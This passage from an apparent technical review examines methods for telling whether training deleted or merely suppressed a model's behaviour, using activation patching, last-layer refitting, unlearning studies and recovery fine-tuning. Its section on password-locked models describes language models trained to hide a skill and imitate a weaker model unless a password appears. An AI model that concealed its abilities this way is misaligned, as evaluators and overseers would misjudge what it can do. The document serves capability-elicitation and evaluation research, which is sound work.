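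A failed transplant therefore needs a positive control, such as transplanting the subject of the question, which both models still handle well. If the fine-tuned model responds to a transplanted subject, such as chest pain, but ignores the transplanted tag, the two models' representations are at least broadly compatible and the failure is specific to the tag. If it produces nonsense, the test is inconclusive about the tag.

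The tester could also fit a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and apply it before the transplant. The tester should fit the map on prompts without the tag. Otherwise, the fitting could build into the map the connection that the test is supposed to detect.

### A direction that sets reliance on context

*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* provides the clearest positive case. The prompts contained a false statement, such as that the capital of France is London, followed by an instruction either to listen only to the context or to ignore it. The instruction is the condition, and the correct answer is London under the first instruction and Paris under the second. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct until it followed both instructions well, then patched activations at the last token between runs with the two instructions.

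Copying the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in both directions. Yet when the researchers decoded the intermediate activations, the answer from the context had a low probability until after layer 24. Layers 12 to 16 therefore seem to encode which source the model should use, and later layers seem to retrieve the answer from it.

They then looked for a single direction at layer 16 that carried the choice. For a direction u of length 1, the patch replaces only the part of the recipient's activations that lies along it:

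h′ = h_recipient − (u · h_recipient) u + (u · h_donor) u

Training adjusted u to make the donor's answer as likely as possible after the patch, while the model's weights stayed fixed. After training, the researchers no longer needed a donor, so they removed the instruction from the prompt and set the value along u by hand, to 6 for "use the context" and −6 for "ignore it". The model then gave both right answers for 83 percent of the test items, compared with 95 percent when it received the written instructions.

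The same direction worked in the instruct model without the special fine-tuning, where accuracy reached 73 percent, well above the score with written instructions. That model's later layers could evidently use the choice, but a written instruction didn't set the value reliably. Across several versions of the model, accuracy correlated strongly, at 0.91, with how far apart the two instructions pushed the value along u. In the weaker versions, the instruction's influence seems to fade before reaching this point.

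The result shows that the instruct model had an unused ability. It does not show that training can hide an ability, because the instruct model had not lost an earlier skill. If reward training had caused such a weakness, the result would be good evidence of suppression. The transfer also had limits. The score was 0 percent in the base model with no examples in the prompt, and the direction had relatively little effect in a separately fine-tuned version of the base model. The researchers suggest that the fine-tuned version's weights had moved furthest from those of the model where they found u, a mismatch that can spoil a cross-model patch.

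### Swapping a stored image during an answer

The condition's location can also change while the model writes. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a counting task. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-VL-32B a picture and the correct answer to a first question, which quadrant contained a particular object. The model then had to count the objects of a given colour in that quadrant. When a transformer generates text, it stores numbers called *keys* and *values* for each earlier token, which attention uses to find and read that token. The researchers replaced the keys and values of all the image tokens, at every layer, with those from a picture with different colours and therefore a different correct count. They left the keys and values of the text tokens unchanged.

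Swapping in the donor picture's stored numbers before the model had written the relevant colours made it give the donor picture's count more often. After the model had written enough of those colours, the swap produced no detectable increase. Replacing an image's stored numbers with the same numbers reproduced the original answer exactly in every case checked, so the procedure itself caused no damage. Changing an object outside the relevant quadrant caused no clear loss of accuracy.

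The researchers also blocked attention to the image at the same points, and accuracy fell only when they did so before the model had written the colours. That drop alone could reflect either lost information or general disruption. The swap distinguishes the two, because general disruption wouldn't favour the donor's count.

A tester who tried the swap only near the end of an answer might conclude that the model ignores its image, even though the model had already used the image to write the colours earlier in the answer. The same could happen with an audience tag. Once the first paragraph is technical, later words may depend more on that paragraph than on the tag.

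Some information from the image also seems to stay in the activations of the text, where a swap of the image tokens alone would miss it. Osaka and colleagues gave the model an identical 64-token opening and blocked its access to the image from then on. Accuracy fell from 87 to 81 percent if the question's tokens had been able to attend to the image, and from 80 to 66 percent if they had not. The difference between the two losses is 8 points, with a 95 percent interval from 1 to 15. The tests before and after the colours appeared used only this model and artificial scenes, and the researchers leave open whether writing the colours causes the change or just accompanies it.

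### Restoring forgotten classes

Jang and colleagues used cross-model patching to test whether image classifiers had deleted a class or only suppressed it. They compared 12 methods of *unlearning*, which is meant to remove the influence of chosen training data. In their main example, they used each method to try to make a vision transformer forget birds, one of the ten classes it had learned from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. One of the 12 methods was the retraining without birds described earlier.

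They first broke the activations into features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that describes each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. At each of three layers they picked the 20 features that best identified birds. Removing these from the original model lowered its accuracy on birds by 95 to 99 percentage points and hardly affected the other classes. They then showed the same bird to the original and unlearned models, and changed the value f of each selected feature in the unlearned model to:

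f_new = f_unlearned + 10 (f_original − f_unlearned)

These are some of the results, as the percentage of birds that the model labelled correctly:

| Method | Before patching | Patched at layer 8 | Patched at layer 9 | Patched at layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without birds | 0.0 | 95.7 | 99.6 | 99.4 |
| Training birds on random labels | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SalUn | 0.0 | 63.3 | 72.8 | 96.3 |
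| Bad-T | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| EU-K, which resets layers | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Eight of the 12 methods exceeded 80 percent in at least one layer. Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods only suppress a class, and that even retraining leaves features from pretraining in place. The second claim is plausible because the network was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which includes many kinds of birds.

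The tenfold factor is another reason the answer may have come from the donor, especially since the researchers chose features that mark birds. If a feature has a value of 1 in the original model and 0 in the unlearned one, the formula sets it to 10, a strength that neither model produced for that photograph. The test shows that the unlearned model's later layers turn a very strong bird signal into the label "bird", but not that the model can still produce such a signal itself.

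The retrained model's score is especially odd because its final training contained no birds. If its ten-class output layer was new then, nothing had taught that layer to connect bird features with the label. A large enough push might have lowered the scores of the other nine classes until "bird" had the highest score. The zeros for EU-K are evidence against the push producing "bird" in any network, but they don't rule out this explanation for the retrained one.

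Jang and colleagues tested a second dataset, ImageNette, with gas pumps as the forgotten class. Patching the retrained model restored 43 percent at layer 8, 85 percent at layer 9 and 99 percent at layer 10. They suggest that more complex classes form in deeper layers. The same rise would also occur if deeper donor features were closer to the final answer.

The low scores are also ambiguous. The researchers regard EU-K's zeros as effective deletion, but the bird features could be intact at layer 8 if the layers that EU-K reset come after the patched ones and can no longer read those features. The reverse transplant would test this by putting EU-K's activations into the original model and checking whether it recognises the birds. For Bad-T, the patch reduced accuracy from 9.5 percent to almost zero. Because the patch destroyed recognition that the model still had, its failure to restore the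 rest is weak evidence of deletion.

Three controls would help decide between the two readings of the high scores. The most obvious is to replace the factor of 10 with 1, which inserts exactly the donor's values. Making equally large changes to random features would show how often a change of that size produces "bird" by accident. Repeating the test on a model that never saw a bird, even in pretraining, would show how much of the effect the donor's values can produce by themselves.

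### Backup heads

Necessity tests can fail because the model compensates for the disabled part. In the task with Mark and Rebecca, several *name mover* heads in GPT-2 small copy the right name to the output. When a tester disables them, *backup* name movers do the copying instead. Suppose one head in the medical assistant contributes 3 of the 4.4 units of log-odds between the two tags, and disabling it causes a backup head to contribute 2. The gap falls by only 1, so the tester underestimates the head's normal role by two-thirds.

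Fine-tuning can change which heads are the backups. When Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on correct examples of the task, one backup head began to work as a regular name mover, and its contribution to the correct name's logit rose from 0.4 to 1.8. Disabling the same head before and after fine-tuning is therefore not a fair comparison, because the rest of the model may compensate differently each time.

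Disabling the main heads and their backups together gives a better estimate of what the whole group does. The tester can also measure what a head adds to the output directly, with all later heads fixed at their normal activations so that they can't react. Osaka and colleagues likewise note that if blocking attention doesn't change accuracy, the image information may have reached the answer by another route.

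### Dormant routes

A patch can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching along a chosen direction can change the output as if it had changed a feature, but do so by activating a *dormant* route that the model doesn't normally use for that feature.

Three numbers are enough for an example. Let c be 1 for a clinician and −1 for a patient, and suppose that a layer's activations and the model's output are:

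h = (c, 0, c)

output = h₁ + 2h₂

Only the first number normally carries the condition to the output. The second is always zero, so that route is dormant, and the output ignores the third. A tester now patches along the direction u = (0, 1, 1)/√2, which doesn't involve the first number at all. The recipient is a patient run with activations (−1, 0, −1), and the donor is a clinician run with (1, 0, 1). Replacing the part of the recipient along u gives:

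h′ = (−1, 1, 0)

The output is now −1 + 2 = 1, the same as the donor's. By the usual measure, the patch transferred 100 percent of the effect, although the model never uses that direction to carry the condition. The patch moved part of the difference between the runs from the third number into the second, where it could affect the output.

Patching the two parts of the direction separately shows that the original result is misleading. Copying the second number changes nothing because it is zero in both runs, and copying the third changes nothing because the output doesn't depend on it. Copying the complete activations avoids the problem in this example because the donor's second number is also zero.

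Makelov and colleagues don't reject patching along directions, but they ask for more evidence that the model uses the direction. Researchers dispute whether "illusion" is the right word for the effect, and *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) responds to the 2023 paper's argument.

The direction that sets reliance on context may act through a dormant route, because it was trained for its effect on the answer. It also works on other datasets and in related models, which makes an accident less likely, but related models could share the dormant route. This concern applies less to the evidence that layers 12 to 16 matter, because those patches copied complete attention outputs instead of using a trained direction.

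For a lost condition, a patch that activates a dormant pathway isn't always a mistake, because it may have revived the suppressed pathway the tester was looking for. But a search over many directions may also find a way to produce technical answers in a model that never responded to the tag. Testers can measure how easily this happens by running the same search on such a model as a control. If the search works equally well on the control, its success in the fine-tuned assistant is no evidence that the old pathway survived.

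## Can retraining only the last layer restore the conditional behaviour?

*Last-layer retraining* changes how a model turns its activations into an output, without changing the activations themselves as patching does. The tester freezes every layer except the final linear one, collects a small dataset in which the shortcut no longer predicts the right answer, and fits a new final layer to it. If the conditional behaviour returns, the frozen layers still supply enough information to produce it, but this doesn't show that the model ever used that information.

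### Birds on the wrong background

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed a version of last-layer retraining called *deep feature reweighting* to repair classifiers that rely on shortcuts. One of their tests used Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds, in which the classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the bird in 95 percent of the 4,795 training images, all but 240, so a classifier can do well by detecting water.

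The usual measure is *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy on any of the four combinations of bird and background. A classifier that used only the background would score near zero.

Kirichenko and colleagues ran the trained network on separate images and saved the 2,048 numbers that enter its final layer. They kept every image from the smallest group and the same number from each of the others, about 500 in total, and fitted a logistic regression to them. They repeated this with ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights. The results on two image and two text benchmarks were:

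| Task | Shortcut | Worst group, before (%) | Worst group, after (%) | Average, before (%) | Average, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA, hair colour | Gender | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI, relation between two sentences | Negation words | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments, toxic comments | Mention of a demographic group | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

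Average accuracy fell because the average gives most weight to the common groups, where the shortcut helps. The worst-group scores were close to those of Group DRO, a method that trains the whole network with group labels.

Kirichenko and colleagues infer that the networks had learned the intended features but given them too little weight. Another of their experiments supports this without retraining the last layer. They trained a network only on birds with matching backgrounds, and its worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images was 38.4 percent. Replacing the backgrounds with plain grey raised this to 94 percent, which shows that the network could recognise the birds but the original backgrounds had overridden this in its predictions.

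That ability came mostly from the networks' earlier training on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, however. Refitting the last layer of an ImageNet network that had never trained on Waterbirds gave 88.7 percent, and training on Waterbirds first added only about four points. On CelebA, by contrast, ImageNet features alone gave 73.1 percent, while a network trained on CelebA from random weights went from 39.8 to 85.0 percent after the refit, so the biased training itself must have taught the network much of what the new layer used.

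Whether retraining the last layer can restore a lost condition depends more on whether the old features survived than on whether the model learned new ones. When Kirichenko and colleagues removed the rarer combinations of bird and background from the Waterbirds training data, retraining the last layer still reached 89.9 percent, about as good as with the original ImageNet features. Training on data where the background always predicted the label had not noticeably damaged those features.

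### Why the new data must break the shortcut

Some earlier results suggested that refitting on data with the same shortcut could also help. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* by varying the ratio of rare to common examples from 0.05 to 1, independently in the training and refitting data. Refitting gave significant gains only when the refitting data were better balanced than the training data, and it lowered worst-group accuracy when they were less balanced. The pattern held for image networks and for BERT on the two text tasks, although exactly equal groups did not work best on MultiNLI.

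A simplified loss from Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, explains why balance has this effect. Let a be the log-odds that the intended feature contributes to the right answer, and s the log-odds that the shortcut contributes to the answer it suggests. If the two agree in a share λ of examples, the loss is:

L = −λ ln σ(a + s) − (1 − λ) ln σ(a − s)

When the network doesn't yet use the intended feature, a = 0 and the loss is lowest at s = ln(λ / (1 − λ)). With 90 percent agreement (λ = 0.9), this gives s = 2.2. With 50 percent agreement (λ = 0.5), the loss is lowest at s = 0 for any value of a. Balanced data therefore push the shortcut's weight to zero, while on data with the old correlation, keeping the shortcut lowers the new layer's loss.

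Qiu and colleagues also found that small networks trained on artificial bit sequences learned the shortcut and the intended rule in separate groups of neurons. If the shortcut correlated strongly with the label, its neurons persisted even after the network had learned the intended rule. Refitting the final layer worked by reducing its weights on the shortcut neurons relative to the others. In image networks, they fitted one final layer to the shortcut and another to the intended feature, and found that few neurons had large weights in both.

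Qiu and colleagues note that the intended feature and the shortcut may not separate so cleanly in real data. If the same neuron responds to both, increasing its weight strengthens both. The new layer can cancel the shortcut only if other neurons carry enough information to subtract it.

### When too little of the signal remains

Training can also leave the intended feature so weak that a new layer can't recover it well. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, analysed a linear network that predicts a number y from an intended signal u and a shortcut z. In training, y equals u plus noise with variance v_u, and z equals y plus noise with variance v_z. The lowest training loss comes from a mixture that gives u the weight:

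α = v_z / (v_u + v_z)

The network relies less on whichever feature is noisier. Suppose v_u is 0.04 and v_z is 0.01, so α is 0.2, and the network stores only the mixture:

h = 0.2u + 0.8z

In the refit data, z is no longer related to y and contains only its own noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1. To restore u to full strength, the new layer has to multiply h by 5, which gives u + 4z. The error from z then has a standard deviation of 0.4, twice that of the noise in y. If the two noise levels were swapped, α would be 0.8 and the error from z would have a standard deviation of only 0.05.

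Ye, Zou and Zhang checked the prediction by refitting the last layer of pretrained image networks before and after training on a task with a shortcut. They made the intended feature noisier by flipping some of the labels. On Waterbirds, training raised worst-group accuracy after refitting by 1.8 points with no labels flipped, but lowered it by 5.5 points with 10 percent flipped. On images that joined a photograph to a digit, the change ranged from a 6.7-point gain to a 12-point loss, depending on how noisy each half was.

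These losses show that training can make a feature harder for a linear layer to recover than it was in the base model. Training with a reward model that often misjudges whether an answer suits its audience might also make an audience tag harder to recover, but this is a guess because these experiments used classifiers trained on labels. A tester can check by applying the same refit to the base and fine-tuned models.

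### Refitting the medical assistant

The benchmarks above involve competing features within an image or a text. None refits a generative language model to restore its use of a condition in the prompt, so using the method for that purpose relies on extrapolating from classifiers. The closest benchmark is MultiNLI, where the classifier judges whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. The first sentence is in effect the condition, and a negation word in the second offers a shortcut that doesn't need it. The refit improved worst-group accuracy by 8.8 points, but that score doesn't measure whether swapping the first sentence changes the answer as it should.

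For the invented medical assistant, the tester could reduce the choice of style to a single token, A for technical or B for plain. The refit data would contain each question twice, once with each tag, along with the correct letter, so the question alone would predict the letter only half the time. After refitting the output weights for A and B, the tester would run the swap test on questions not in the refit data.

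Held-out questions are essential because the refitted layer can easily overfit. If each final activation has 4,096 numbers, the choice between A and B depends on 4,096 weights and a constant, which is normally enough to fit any labels for 1,000 prompts perfectly, including random ones. Refitting the entire output layer would increase the risk of overfitting, since with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens it has more than 500 million weights. In some models the output layer shares its weights with the input layer, and the tester has to separate the two so that the refit doesn't change how the model processes the prompt.

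The change needed in the last layer depends on how the condition lost its effect. The assistant trained toward plain answers with a reward that ignored the tag has log-odds of a technical answer of −2.0 for clinicians and −6.4 for patients. Adding 4.2 to both restores the base model's behaviour, so changing one constant in the output layer is enough. In the other reward-trained assistant, the gap in log-odds between the tags has shrunk to a tenth of its original size. If its final activations contain no stronger trace of the tag, the new layer has to multiply the remaining difference by about ten, which also amplifies any unrelated variation in the same direction.

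### A refit that fails although nothing was deleted

Like a linear probe, a final linear layer can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose the assistant should give exact doses to clinicians but not to patients, and must answer yes-or-no questions about whether to do so. Let x be 0 for "Should the reply include the dose?" and 1 for "Should the reply leave out the dose?", and let c be 1 for a clinician and 0 for a patient.

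| Question | c = patient | c = clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Include the dose? (x = 0) | No | Yes |
| Leave out the dose? (x = 1) | Yes | No |

The correct answer is yes when exactly one of x and c is 1, a rule called *exclusive or* (XOR). If the final activations hold only x and c, the output layer computes a score px + qc + r and answers yes when it is positive. The two yes cases require p + r > 0 and q + r > 0, so p + q + 2r must be positive. The two no cases require r < 0 and p + q + r < 0, so the same sum must be negative. No weights satisfy both conditions, and a linear layer gets at most three of the four cases right. Logistic regression trained on equal numbers of the four cases does worse, because its fitted weights are all zero and it gives yes a probability of 0.5 in every case.

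The base model could have solved the task with one extra neuron in an earlier layer:

output = x + c − 2 max(0, x + c − 1)

The neuron max(0, x + c − 1) is active only when both x and c are 1, and it makes the model answer no in that case. If fine-tuning changes the −1 to −2, the neuron always outputs zero, and the final layer receives only x and c. Refitting that layer does not restore the behaviour, although changing that one number back would restore it completely.

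It would be wrong to conclude that the pathway was gone. Updating deeper layers can repair this kind of fault, but it also gives the model more freedom to learn a new rule.

### A refit that succeeds although nothing was restored

The opposite mistake can occur when the rule is simple. Consider an assistant that never learned to adjust its style, but whose attention copies the tag to the last token of the prompt anyway. Its final activations contain a number b, which is 1 for clinicians and 0 for patients, and the output layer gives b a weight of zero. The refit can set the log-odds of a technical answer to:

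−2.2 + 4.4b

The assistant now behaves exactly like the base model and passes the swap test on new questions too. But it learned the rule from the refit data, and there was no old pathway to restore.

Kirichenko and colleagues found a real case of this when they tested their own method. Their images had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder to classify in the bottom half. They trained a network on the top half alone, then refitted its last layer on whole images whose labels depended on the bottom half. The refitted network was 92.5 percent accurate at telling a 7 from a 9, 92.1 percent at telling coats from dresses, and 61.4 percent at telling cars from trucks.

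The network had never seen a coat or a dress. Other networks were instead trained on whole images in which the top half always revealed the answer. The refit did clearly better with these than with a network trained only on the top half, but only on the digits, where it reached about 99 percent. On the clothes and vehicles, it did about equally well with both, so those results are no evidence that training on whole images had taught the networks anything about the bottom half.

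The remedy is to run the same refit on a *never-had-it control*, a comparable model that never learned the conditional behaviour. Both refits must use the same examples, limits on the weights and held-out test.

| Fine-tuned model after refit | Control after refit | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Poor | Useful features survived, and the old output layer gave them too little weight |
| Good | Good | The refit can teach the rule by itself, so the result says little about the old pathway |
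| Poor | Poor | The loss may lie in earlier layers, or the rule may need more than a linear layer |
| Poor | Good | Fine-tuning has made the condition harder to read than in a model that never used it |

### Tests on classes that developers tried to remove

The closest tests to this control come from studies of unlearning. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) examined image classifiers that had unlearned one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, fitting a new linear layer to each network's frozen features with the original labels. After unlearning with any of four methods, the networks no longer identified any images of the forgotten class, but the new layer identified between 70.2 and 83.4 percent of them, far more than for a network retrained without the class. After a fifth method, SCRUB, the new layer identified 46.0 percent, close to the result for the retrained network. Without that comparison, 46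 percent might have been mistaken for evidence that much of the information about the class had survived.

A similar experiment in *FG-OrIU* (2026) recovered 15 to 70 percent of the original performance with a new output layer. This result is harder to interpret because the layer was trained on the entire training set, including the forgotten classes, and could have learned them afresh. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) updates the output layer with randomly generated activations, so it needs no real examples, only the unlearned model and the identity of the missing class.

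In two other studies, much of the apparent forgetting came from changes to the output layer. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) found that unlearning methods mainly turned the final layer's weights away from the forgotten classes' features, which remained in the layers below. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (2026) found that several methods lowered the forgotten class's constant term, which makes a network less likely to choose that class whatever the image shows.

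Training that isn't meant to remove anything can have a similar effect. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) tracked networks as they learned new tasks while replaying some old examples. A small number of old examples kept the old classes linearly separable in the features, but keeping the output layer accurate took far more. In pretrained networks, the features hardly deteriorated. A language model's output layer could be similarly fragile under reward training, but that is untested here, and a classifier's output layer performs a much simpler task.

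Even a good control may differ from the fine-tuned model in more than whether it ever learned to use the condition. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) examines whether unlearned networks lack features that retraining without the data would have produced, and whether this changes how they adapt later. For the medical assistant, the closest control would be a copy of the model from before it learned to use audience tags, given the same reward training. If no such copy exists any more, the developer would have to train one, and the tester should use a swap test to check that its output doesn't depend on the tag before using it as a control.

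## Does cheap fine-tuning revive an old pathway or teach a new one?

Recovery fine-tuning can change any layer, so it can repair faults that a new last layer can't reach. It can also teach the behaviour from nothing, and the difference between reviving and teaching shows up in the cost. The *recovery cost* is the number of training examples, or training steps, that a model needs to reach a set score on the swap test. The tester measures it for the fine-tuned model and for a never-had-it control, then calculates the *savings*:

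savings = 1 − (cost for the fine-tuned model) / (cost for the control)

Suppose the target for the medical assistant is a 70-point gap between the two tags on new questions, and the control needs 400 examples to reach it. If the reward-trained assistant needs 20, the savings are 1 − 20/400 = 0.95, and most of what it needed was probably still in its weights. If it needs 380, the savings are 0.05, and retraining it takes almost as many examples as teaching the control. Savings are negative if it needs more examples than the control, which can happen when reward training has left a strong habit that the new examples first have to undo.

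A quick recovery is hard to interpret without the control. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), several kinds of edit stopped a model from producing a memorised secret, and training on the secret brought it back in one to three steps. The paper concludes that a secret that returns in one step was never removed. But the unedited model, which already knew the secret, took two steps by the same measure, so the test can't distinguish such small differences. The step counts also don't cover a model that had never seen the secret, which might learn a single string almost as fast.

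Training on background text that left out the secret gave the opposite result. Over 50 steps, the edited model never assigned the secret a probability above 0.0026, and a randomly initialised control stayed below 0.016. By that test, the edited model looks like one that never knew the secret, although a probe still detected the secret perfectly.

### What changes the cost

Twenty passes over 20 examples take as many steps as one pass over 400, but a model may learn much less from the 20. For a conditional pathway, it is usually better to measure fine-tuning in examples rather than steps, and to train each model on them until it stops improving.

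The learning rate can create or hide savings. Both models may fail to reach the target within the training budget if the rate is very low, or reach it within a few steps if the rate is very high. The best rate may also differ between the two models, so the tester should tune the rate separately for each and compare their best results.

Many testers train only a small *adapter*, such as LoRA, in which the change to each weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, this means training 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A small adapter may be able to switch an old pathway back on but not build a new one. If so, using one makes the difference from the control clearer. A failure with a small adapter is less informative, because the repair may need more changes than the adapter allows. Samanta and colleagues advise researchers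 to specify which parameters can change, because recovery in their toy network depended on that choice.

The choice of fine-tuning examples also affects whether an old behavior returns. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) tested models that had unlearned facts about particular entities. Training on other entities in the same format brought the facts back, but training on the same entities in a different format did not. The earlier BLUR benchmark paper had concluded that topic matters most. If format is the stronger influence, tagged questions about car repair might revive the medical assistant's use of the tag better than untagged text about chest pain.

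### Reverse fine-tuning

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) established this kind of test in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, using small transformers whose abilities they had chosen. In the main task, each prompt contained a string of letters and a marker naming the letter to count, so the marker was a conditional input. In pretraining, the marker named "a" most often. Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned the models only on prompts whose marker named "b". In some runs, they also arranged the strings so that "b" always occurred exactly once more than "a".

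That arrangement lets a model take a shortcut by counting "a" as before and adding one. The models that had rarely counted "b" in pretraining seem to have done this. They became poor at giving the count of "a" when asked, but a linear probe could usually still read that count from their activations. If the fine-tuning had used a small learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons was enough to revive the old ability. Jain and colleagues call such a thin layer of changes over an existing ability a *wrapper*.

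They next trained the models to count "a" again, which they call *reverse fine-tuning*. Their control had learned to count "b" in pretraining and now had to learn "a" for the first time. It needed about 4,500 steps to reach perfect accuracy, and got there only with the larger of two learning rates. The savings in this table follow from the reported step counts:

| Share of pretraining prompts asking for "b" | Steps to recover counting "a" | Savings |
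|---|---|---|
| 10 or 30 percent | 100 to 1,000 | 0.78 to 0.98 |
| 0.1 percent | About 3,000 | 0.33 |

The figures in the first row are rough because they are the number of steps until the models began to do well, while the control's figure is the number of steps until it reached perfect accuracy.

Low savings can exaggerate the damage to an ability, as the second row shows. In that group, Jain and colleagues found the wrapper, and removing a few neurons could revive the ability, yet retraining saved only a third of the steps. Training follows the slope of the loss, which doesn't necessarily lead to the smallest repair.

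### A control that never saw the behaviour

Jain and colleagues also used models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, with instructions to include features such as a twist. They fine-tuned the models not to write twists, using several methods and two learning rates, and then trained them to write twists again. The control's pretraining data had contained no twists. These are some of the results, as the percentage of generated stories with a twist:

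| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, larger rate | 44 | 81 | 81 | 82 |
| Filtering and randomisation, larger rate | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Filtering and randomisation, smaller rate | 12 | 44 | 81 | 81 |
| Control | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

The first model was still writing many twists before the retraining, so its quick rise is weak evidence of recovery. The two models in the middle rows started level with the control and were ahead of it after 30 and 300 steps.

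These rows also show why a whole learning curve is better than a single target: the choice of target can reverse the conclusion. With a target of 50 percent, the model in the second row needs at most 30 steps and the control needs more than 300, so the savings exceed 0.9. With a target of 80 percent, the savings are negative, because the control reaches it within 3,000 steps and the model in the second row doesn't.

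The differences are also noisy. All but one of the percentages Jain and colleagues report for this test match a count out of 16, which suggests that each was measured on about 16 stories. The gap between 75 and 81 percent would then be a difference of one story. The broader pattern is more reliable, since all six fine-tuned models were ahead of the control after 300 steps, although four of them had also started ahead.

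A model that put a twist in every story would score 100 percent on the test, so the test doesn't quite measure conditional behaviour. A swap test would also include requests for stories without a twist.

Filtering the pretraining data gives a cleaner control than training an ability out, because no trace of the ability can be left over. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) filters a sensitive subject out of the pretraining data of larger language models. *SoK* (Ren, Xing et al., 2025), a survey of unlearning, uses the same idea to define success. An unlearned model should match, as closely as possible, the output probabilities of a model retrained without the unwanted data. Matching outputs isn't enough to show that a model has lost a condition, because a suppressed pathway can produce the same outputs as a missing one.

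To make a control for the medical assistant, the developer would leave out the audience tags but keep everything else about clinicians and patients. The reward-trained assistant can write for both groups. If the control couldn't, it would need extra fine-tuning to learn medical vocabulary, and the old pathway would appear to have survived better than it had.

### Skills behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) hid skills in language models by training them to do a task well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model if it didn't. Performance stayed high with the password, which showed that the models still had the skill. The researchers then fine-tuned them on prompts without the password. A few good demonstrations were often enough to restore most of the skill, and demonstrations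 from one kind of problem usually restored it on other kinds too. Poor demonstrations restored less, however many were used.

Tasks with long answers needed very few demonstrations, sometimes only one, while multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. Each long answer gives a model many tokens to learn from and is harder to memorise than a single letter. Retraining the medical assistant on full answers should therefore take fewer examples than retraining it to choose A for technical or B for plain. The control has to train on the same form of answer.

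In a toy version of the experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues compared models that were locked throughout training with models that first learned the skill without a lock and then acquired one in fine-tuning. The models locked throughout training needed two to four times as much data to unlock to the same extent. Both groups had the skill, so the amount of data needed must also depend on how training built in the lock.

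A tester could use a password-locked model as a positive control, a case in which recovery should succeed. For the medical assistant, the tester would train a copy of the base model to ignore the audience tag unless the prompt contains a password. If recovery fine-tuning without the password fails on this copy, its failure on the reward-trained assistant is little evidence that the pathway is gone. If it succeeds on the copy with 20 examples, the tester learns roughly how many examples it takes to revive at least one kind of surviving pathway.

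### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Recovery is easier to interpret when the retraining data cannot contain the information being tested. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) took facts that a model was supposed to have unlearned and randomly divided them into two sets, T and V. They chose the facts so that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the others. They then retrained the model on T and tested it on V. If accuracy on V returns, the information must have been in the weights.

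They tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. Gradient difference lowers the probability of the unwanted text while training normally on other text. RMU disturbs the model's activations on unwanted subjects. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. Each T contained 628 questions and each V 157. They then calculated:

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining)

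For facts learned in pretraining, such as the years of historical events, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with every method, as long as the unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other abilities.

The ratio makes recovery look somewhat better than it is, because the questions were multiple choice. If the original model scored 80 percent and guessing gave 25 percent, a model that only guessed would still have a recovery rate of 31 percent. A recovery rate of 88 percent would mean that the model had regained 83 percent of the original advantage over guessing.

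The exception was information that the model had first learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught a model random birth years for invented people, then applied the same three methods. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35 percent for the other two. As a check, they trained on T a model that had never learned the birth years, and its accuracy on V never exceeded 31.2 percent. So if the original model knew nearly all the birth years, a recovery rate below 35 percent means that training on T restored almost none of the lost knowledge.

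Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that later training can easily reverse, though they tried only one dataset of this kind. This matters for conditional inputs because a developer may well use fine-tuning to teach a model to use an audience tag, and that pathway could be easier to delete than a fact from pretraining.

Information learned in fine-tuning can also remain in a model after unlearning hides it. Deeb and Roger taught the model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98 percent. They then froze those layers and ran the unlearning on the second half, so the information had to remain in the first. Accuracy on the birthdays fell to 35 percent, but retraining on T quickly raised it to 83 percent.

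*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) adapts the test to 18 concepts. It retrains the model on paragraphs that discuss the concept but don't directly answer the test questions, and it treats any recovery as a sign that the unlearning had only suppressed the information. That inference needs a control, because a model that never knew the concept might also improve by using the paragraphs to rule out wrong answers.

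### Retraining on some conditions and testing on others

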